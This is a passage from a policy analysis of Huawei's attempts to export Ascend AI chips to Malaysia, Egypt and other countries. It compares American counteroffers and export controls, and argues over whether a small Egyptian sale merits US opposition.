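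### Malaysia's one-day announcement

On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". It would install 3,000 units by 2026 and use a model from DeepSeek. The partners were Huawei, the Malaysian company Skyvast, and Leadyo, a Chinese chip-testing firm.

Reports differ on whether the 3,000 planned "units" were servers (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry*, 2025) or chips (TrendForce, 2025). Skyvast's first server reportedly had eight Ascend chips, so 3,000 servers like it would have contained 24,000 chips. The smaller figure is more plausible because Huawei was then offering other countries only a few thousand chips. At 3,000 chips, the project would be about one and a half times the size of the Egyptian bid.

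David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, immediately wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation, and the trade ministry called the project a private initiative that was not part of any agreement between governments. It also promised to respect applicable export controls.

After the retraction, it remained unclear whether Ascend chips were already in use in Malaysia. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* reports that Teo said in her speech that eight were already running Skyvast's cloud. According to Malay Mail (2025), a Huawei spokesman told reporters that the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. Both statements could be true if Skyvast got its server from a reseller or on loan. Teo could also have been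 wrong. There is no public sign that Skyvast later installed the 3,000 chips.

Domino Theory, a news and analysis site, pointed to what Malaysia stood to lose. Malaysia and the United States had begun talks on tariffs and chip exports two weeks before the speech, and a Malaysian delegation was in Washington in the days after the retraction. American companies had also announced very large investments:

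| Company | Planned investment in Malaysia |
|---|---|
| Oracle | $6.5 billion, with room for up to 131,000 Nvidia chips |
| Amazon | $6.2 billion |
| Nvidia, with the Malaysian group YTL | $4.3 billion |
| Google | $2 billion |
| Microsoft | $2 billion |

That adds up to about $21 billion, against a Huawei project of perhaps 3,000 chips. Domino Theory concluded that Trump was wise to scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped Malaysia at the equivalent of 49,901 H100 chips through 2027, because Malaysia would have had less reason to drop Huawei if less American computing power had been available. The argument is reasonable, but the rule let companies exceed the cap in return for security guarantees, so it might have limited supply less than the cap suggests. Malaysia's retraction within a day also looks more like a response to White House displeasure than a new assessment of chip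 supplies.

### Malaysia's second look at Huawei

Sixteen months later, Malaysia was considering Huawei again. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a reprint of a 7 September Bloomberg article, reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's hardware for its 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) sovereign AI project.

This plan is more serious than the first because it is a government project with a budget, and Telekom Malaysia has already won the public tender to run the infrastructure. The budget is about twelve times what the chips in the Egyptian bid might cost, though it has to cover much more than chips. Wang (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the number of chips was still unclear.

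Malaysia is considering the 910C, which Stan contrasted with the newer 950 line, then in limited production. By SemiAnalysis' figures, the older 910C is faster at 16 bits, with about 0.78 PFLOPS compared with 0.49 for the 950DT offered to Egypt. Its drawback is legal, because the Commerce Department's May 2025 guidance names it.

Malaysia's stated reason is sovereignty. *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (Kannan, 2026) reports that the system would hold sensitive government, military and intelligence data, and that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has publicly worried about the US CLOUD Act. This is a good argument against hiring an American cloud company, but a weak one against American chips, because Telekom Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and run them itself. Its AI computing service already uses Nvidia hardware.

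Price may explain more of Malaysia's interest in Huawei chips. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) reported steep discounts from Huawei during a global memory shortage that could last until 2030. Telekom Malaysia also has Huawei equipment in its cloud network, so its engineers know the supplier.

The United States has objected that an untrusted supplier shouldn't handle intelligence data. It was also preparing packages of hardware and finance for developing countries. Malaysian security officials planned to visit Washington later in September to discuss the matter. According to Kannan, Malaysia was considering an additional tender in which Nvidia and AMD could compete for the project. If that happens, Huawei's offer will have given Malaysia a better choice of suppliers, even if Huawei doesn't get the contract.

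As of early December, no public report says which supplier was chosen. The November 2026 US chip rule again requires a licence to ship American chips to Malaysia, except to American companies, so Oracle might not need one but Telekom Malaysia apparently would.

Malaysian officials have been working out what the rule means. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington explained its requirements. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that by 1 December he was asking the United States for those names because Malaysia lacked proper records.

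The new rule could push Malaysia toward Huawei or away from it. It makes Nvidia chips slower and less certain to get, which helps Huawei, but it also gives the Commerce Department many more applications to delay if Malaysia picks Ascend. The threat of delays is probably the stronger influence while American companies are still building there, though Malaysia's return to Huawei after the 2025 episode suggests that American displeasure has less effect than it did.

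### Kenya and Brazil

Huawei is not known to have offered Ascend chips to Kenya. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion package for the country, centred on a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. They planned to start with 100 MW and eventually reach one gigawatt, nearly half of Kenya's peak electricity demand, but the project has stalled.

The delay to Kenya's data centre suggests that Gulf money may not solve Egypt's problem. On paper, the Kenyan project had an American technology company, a rich Emirati partner and a local source of clean power. Its size was probably part of the trouble, whereas a system to match Huawei's bid in Egypt would need only about a megawatt of Nvidia equipment and could go into an existing building. Huawei is courting Kenya's government on education and healthcare, according to The Next Web, but nothing suggests that this delayed the data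 centre.

Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American. This is the clearest evidence that a government can order from both countries.

It is unclear whether Egypt could copy Brazil's approach, because Brazil doesn't depend on American military aid and neither of its machines is known to be for the police or the armed forces. The Next Web doesn't identify the chips in the Chinese machine. They may not be Huawei's, since the company was still studying whether to sell the 950 series in Latin America.

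### How the outcomes compare

| Case | Huawei's offer | American offer or pressure | What was agreed | What is running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2025–26 | 910Bs, low thousands | Very large chip deals, later free of licences for some buyers | American deals | Two buildings complete (200 MW), chip count not public |
| Saudi Arabia, 2025–26 | 910Bs, low thousands | Very large chip deals | American deals | Deliveries not public |
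| Thailand, 2025 | 910Bs, low thousands | None known | Nothing known | Nothing known |
| Malaysia, 2025 | 3,000 "units" with Skyvast | White House objections during trade talks | Private project; government withdrew its support | Perhaps one server with eight chips |
| Malaysia, 2026 | 910Cs, number unknown | Objections; possible second tender | Operator chosen, chip supplier not | Nothing yet |
| Kenya, 2024–26 | No known Ascend offer | $1 billion package from Microsoft and G42 | Announced, then stalled | Nothing known |
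| Brazil, 2026 | Chinese machine, chips not identified | American machine | One of each | Both under construction |
| Egypt, 2026 | 2,008 chips, mostly or all 950DTs | Approach to three companies | Nothing announced | Nothing known |

No Ascend exports have been confirmed. Skyvast's eight chips are the only possible export among these cases, and Huawei's denial makes them too doubtful to count. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell the chips abroad without completing a deal, and neither Egypt nor Malaysia has announced a deal since.

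Announcements have been a poor guide to working systems on both sides. Huawei's one public project, in Malaysia, went from 3,000 units to eight chips at most. On the American side, the UAE's campus has made visible progress, but Kenya's data centre has stalled. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of Saudi Arabia's allowance is in use. If Egypt awards its tender, that alone won't be strong evidence that the system will open in 12 months.

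Chip supply explains the Gulf cases best. A buyer with a chance at hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips had no reason to take a few thousand of Huawei's second-best ones. American pressure also contributed in the UAE, where G42 broke with Huawei, but the quality and number of Nvidia's chips would probably have been enough on their own.

Pressure explains Malaysia's 2025 retraction better than a chip shortage does, because the chip supply could not have changed between the speech and the retraction. Huawei might have struggled to deliver anyway, since it was so short of 910Cs that summer that it wouldn't export any.

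Both explanations are weaker for Egypt. Huawei is now offering its newer chips and can spare 2,008 of them, while no American company has confirmed a competing offer. Egypt has nothing like Malaysia's $21 billion of planned American data centres to protect, although the Cassava project's need for Nvidia licences gives the US government some similar influence. Egypt's reliance on American weapons and IMF loans is a bigger concern for its government, but none of these cases shows the United States using military aid or rescue loans to stop an AI chip purchase.

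Finance is the hardest explanation to judge because the loan terms in all of these cases are secret or don't exist yet. There is therefore no example of a government choosing one side's chips for cheaper credit. Huawei's discounts do seem to have helped revive Malaysia's interest, which suggests that price can matter more once Huawei has chips to sell.

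## Is a small Huawei sale worth opposing, and by what means?

A better American offer would be a sensible response to the Huawei bid, but threats probably wouldn't be. The sale would do little for Huawei's business, and Egypt could replace 2,008 chips fairly cheaply if it changed its mind. The recognition software and the access Huawei's staff might have to government records are more concerning than the chips.

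### The case for opposing the sale

The case against the sale rests on four premises:

1. **Demand:** a first sale would prove that foreign governments want Ascend chips.
2. **Dependence:** Egypt would come to rely on Huawei's software, maintenance and upgrades.
3. **Growth:** Huawei would turn small first sales into a large export business, as it did with telecoms equipment.
4. **Influence:** control of Egypt's AI infrastructure would give China political influence there.

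The premises about demand and growth concern what other countries would do, so they don't follow from the premises about dependence and influence, which concern Egypt. Egypt could become completely dependent on Huawei without any other government following its example. Even if all four premises are true, opponents still have to show that stopping a first sale is cheaper than competing for later ones.

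### What a first sale would prove

A win in Egypt would be evidence of real foreign demand, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's version of the Bloomberg report. The Next Web added that a completed sale would prove that Huawei can now supply foreign customers.

The sale would prove less than that, because it would show only that one government had accepted one offer, on terms nobody else has seen. If a Chinese bank had subsidised the deal heavily, other governments would mostly learn that Beijing was willing to pay. An order this small would also show very little about Huawei's ability to fill a large one. Officials elsewhere would learn much more from seeing how well the service in Cairo worked over a year, and poor performance would hurt Huawei.

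The legal precedent could matter more. No government has openly defied the American guidance on Ascend chips. If Egypt bought them and Washington did nothing, other buyers and their banks and contractors would worry less about the guidance. This is the best reason to treat the first sale differently from the second, although Malaysia might set the precedent before Egypt does.

### How dependent would Egypt become?

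Adeli argues that a government building its AI systems around one supplier's technology may depend on it for years. An editor's note in MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips* makes the same argument about systems "established at scale", but 2,008 chips is not a large scale.

There is also evidence that a determined customer can leave Huawei. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that a representative of the Emirati company G42 told researchers the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's. Much of the equipment had already lost a lot of its value, but the total is still over 40 times what the chips in the Egyptian bid might cost.

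G42 was much richer than an Egyptian ministry and had a Microsoft partnership to gain, but Egypt would have much less to replace. By the earlier estimates, Nvidia chips with the same 16-bit computing power would cost about $17 million. If Washington regretted the sale in a few years, it could offer to help pay for replacements.

The software would be harder to replace. iFlytek's recognition system would be connected to street cameras and the population database, and police officers would be used to it, so a new supplier would have to rebuild those connections and retrain the officers. This has little to do with who made the chips, and American software could create the same problem. Azzam, the technology management specialist, told Alhurra that Egypt could reduce its dependence by training local engineers and involving Egyptian companies in operation and maintenance.

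Buyers can also mix American and Chinese technology. In September, the Saudi company Humain released an Arabic model based on one from China's MiniMax, according to Thompson, although the United States had already authorised Humain to buy Nvidia chips. So a country that buys American chips may still run Chinese models, and buying Ascend chips wouldn't commit Egypt to Chinese models either.

### Where the telecoms comparison works

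The Next Web points out that Huawei became the world's largest telecoms supplier partly by making small first shipments to markets that rivals neglected. American AI companies had likewise shown little interest in Egypt. Huawei also employs experienced local staff and might be able to offer Chinese loans, both of which helped it sell phone networks.

Huawei also works by giving host governments some of what they want. El Kadi's (2022) study of the company in North Africa discusses "localization through accommodation". The technology agreements Egypt and China announced in September 2024 look similar. Alhurra reported that they included training for workers, research in chip design and an open-source Arabic language model.

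The comparison is much weaker as a forecast of what happens after the first order:

- **Supply.** Huawei could make enough telecoms equipment to serve much of the world, but it can't make enough Ascend chips for China. If it exported 2,008 chips in the first year and doubled its exports every year, it would take more than six years to reach the computing power of the first 35,000 chips that Washington approved for the Gulf.
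- **Quality.** Huawei's network equipment was cheap and about as good as its rivals'. Its AI chips are far behind Nvidia's.
- **Competition.** The United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment, but it has the world's leading AI chip company.
- **Upgrades.** Phone companies often bought 5G equipment from their 4G supplier because the two had to work together. A data centre can put a new cluster next to an old one and give each its own jobs.

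Even in telecoms, customers could leave Huawei, but slowly. In 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

Chinese technology companies have been making AI and cloud deals in the Gulf for years without this kind of growth. Lee found that much of their work was in surveillance and smart cities rather than large-scale computing, and called it broader than it is deep. That could change if Chinese factories make many more chips.

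### Influence over Egypt

Adeli writes that the builder of Egypt's system would "gain durable influence into how an important regional government is run". Egypt's history suggests that this influence would be limited. The United States gives Egypt $1.3 billion in military aid a year, according to L'Orient Today's *Sissi walks a diplomatic tightrope as he welcomes Xi in Cairo*, yet Egypt chose Huawei for 5G against American advice. The chips in the bid might cost about 3% of one year's aid, so supplying them probably wouldn't win Beijing the obedience that Washington hasn't got with far more money.

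Hamzawy notes that Egypt was the Soviet Union's key Middle Eastern ally in the 1950s and 1960s and isn't trying to become China's. Even the Soviet relationship didn't last. President Anwar Sadat expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972, although Egypt's army still relied on Soviet weapons.

Access to data is a more convincing worry than general political influence. Nadia Helmy, a political scientist at Beni Suef University, told the Egyptian newspaper Veto that the US feared Chinese dominance over infrastructure and sovereign data. Thompson thinks Washington is worried about cybersecurity risks to its agents and companies in Egypt. If a Chinese engineer could search a system that matches faces against the national population database, that could help expose an agent. The risk depends on who runs the system, which is still unclear, rather than on the number of chips.

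### The case for letting it go

The simplest objection to this concern is that the order is tiny. McGuire expected the chip shortage to keep China from supplying data centres abroad, and the same shortage would make much larger orders hard to fill.

The sale would leave fewer chips for Chinese AI developers, which some people might see as a reason to welcome it. But it would barely slow those developers, because the Egyptian order equals only about 1% of the 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install. The argument is stronger for larger exports, because Huawei can't become a big exporter now without holding back AI development at home.

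American policy could remove that constraint. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. About 1,000 H200s would provide as much 16-bit computing power as Huawei's whole offer to Egypt. McGuire warned that if China bought three million H200s in 2026, it could spare its own chips for export. Huawei was already looking for foreign buyers in mid-2025, so the timing of the Egyptian bid doesn't show that he was right.

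American alarm also gives buyers bargaining power. Huawei's offer alone led the State Department to call three of the world's largest technology companies. Any government can now invite a Huawei bid, even if it doesn't intend to accept one, and see what Washington offers. That could become expensive for the United States, which says it is talking to dozens of countries.

None of these arguments is settled, but future events could weaken each of them.

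| Argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A first sale proves demand | Huawei wins in Egypt, but no other government places an order on similar terms |
| Egypt becomes dependent | Egypt moves a working system from Ascend to Nvidia chips within a few months |
| Small sales grow | Huawei makes many more chips, but exports only a few thousand a year |
| Infrastructure brings influence | Egypt buys the chips and still gives sensitive contracts to American companies |
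| The order is too small to matter | Egypt quickly orders several times as many chips |
| Huawei's supply is too short | Huawei delivers tens of thousands of chips abroad while Chinese customers wait |
| Exports leave Chinese developers with less | Chinese developers replace the exported chips with Nvidia's |
| Alarm helps buyers bargain | American offers are no better in countries where Huawei has bid |

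### Export promotion or tight controls?

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who objected to Malaysia's Huawei project in May 2025, was a leading supporter of wide American exports. He wrote then that the administration was scrapping the Biden-era limits on chip exports "just in time", Free Malaysia Today reported. Earlier that month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told senators that the race with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Smith may still be right even though Microsoft would profit from wide exports.

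Security is another argument for exporting. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that supplying the world's AI infrastructure would let Washington see more of what others were developing and give it "a lever to deny adversaries access".

McGuire replied that Huawei's weakness shows the controls on China are working. He wrote that Huawei "is not a threat that justifies loosening controls", and found no large AI cluster outside China owned and operated by a Chinese company. He thinks the best way to stop Huawei from exporting is to keep China short of chips and chipmaking tools.

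The two sides disagree more about China than about Egypt. McGuire argues against selling powerful chips to China, but that argument doesn't rule out an American system for an Egyptian ministry. In Egypt's case, the harder question is what security conditions to attach to such a deal.

The CSIS researchers, who visited the Emirates in late 2024, thought that conditions had worked there so far, since G42 had removed its Huawei equipment to get American chips. But they doubted how far the change went, because G42's Chinese investments had reportedly moved to another Abu Dhabi fund overseen by the same official, and the state-owned telecoms company e& was still working with both Huawei and Microsoft. They also warned that guarding a data centre isn't enough, because people can use its AI chips remotely.

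Supporters of promotion can reply that a long list of conditions makes Huawei more attractive. Azzam told Alhurra that American restrictions could lead developing countries to buy other systems, even slower ones. The Washington Institute notes that China has generally offered Cairo more investment and advanced technology than the United States has, and weapons with far fewer restrictions. Supporters of tight controls can answer that a sale without conditions might keep Huawei out but leave the chips open to misuse.

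Both positions can be tested against events. The case for promotion would look weaker if Egypt received a well-financed American offer with light conditions and still chose Huawei. The case for tight controls would look weaker if Huawei became a large exporter while China still had little access to Nvidia chips.

For a system this small, it seems reasonable to require a known site, logs of remote access, and no resale. Demanding that the whole Egyptian government give up Huawei would be excessive. Adeli describes the current American approach as "negotiated inclusion", in which countries bargain individually for access to chips. The Emirates are the clearest example, though they had far more money to bargain with than Egypt has.

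It would be worse to threaten to withdraw military aid from governments that rely on Chinese AI, as Thompson suggests Washington could. Risking a $1.3 billion relationship over perhaps $40 million in chips makes little sense. The threat would also give Egypt's generals another reason to look for other suppliers.

### What buyers gain and lose

Analysts who look at the contest from the buyers' side tend to be less alarmed. Hamzawy and Selfe (2026) argue in *In the Middle East and North Africa, America and China Converge* that it is an opportunity for governments in the region, not a threat. Ahmed Aboudouh of Chatham House told L'Orient Today that "Egypt is hedging, like everyone else in the region".

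A second offer could help Egypt get better terms, including more training. Serrari Group, a financial information company, expects competition to help Cairo on pricing, financing and technology transfer, but also to force it to choose between two technology systems. Azzam emphasises training because he thinks the project could increase Egypt's dependence if local engineers don't learn how it works.

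Egypt can benefit from the competition without buying both systems, which would cost more to run than one. Suppose the complete system costs $120 million and the winning bidder cuts its price by 10% to beat a rival offer. Egypt would save $12 million. If it bought both systems, a second team of ten engineers at $50,000 each would add $500,000 a year, before the cost of duplicated parts and software.

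Egypt's bargaining power depends on a credible American offer, and most of it would disappear once Egypt signed a long contract. If the winning bidder's final terms were no better than its first, it would be doubtful that competition had helped Egypt, but outsiders can check this only if Egypt publishes both sets of terms.

The choice could also become more political. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes American pressure on other countries to choose between American and Chinese AI. *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), a CNN analysis by John Liu republished in Egypt Independent, suggests that many might find China's pitch more compelling. theCUBE Research considers finance the decisive part of the decision for Egypt, whose external debt it puts at over $165 billion. An American offer with a good loan would therefore probably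 do more to keep Huawei out than another warning about Chinese technology.
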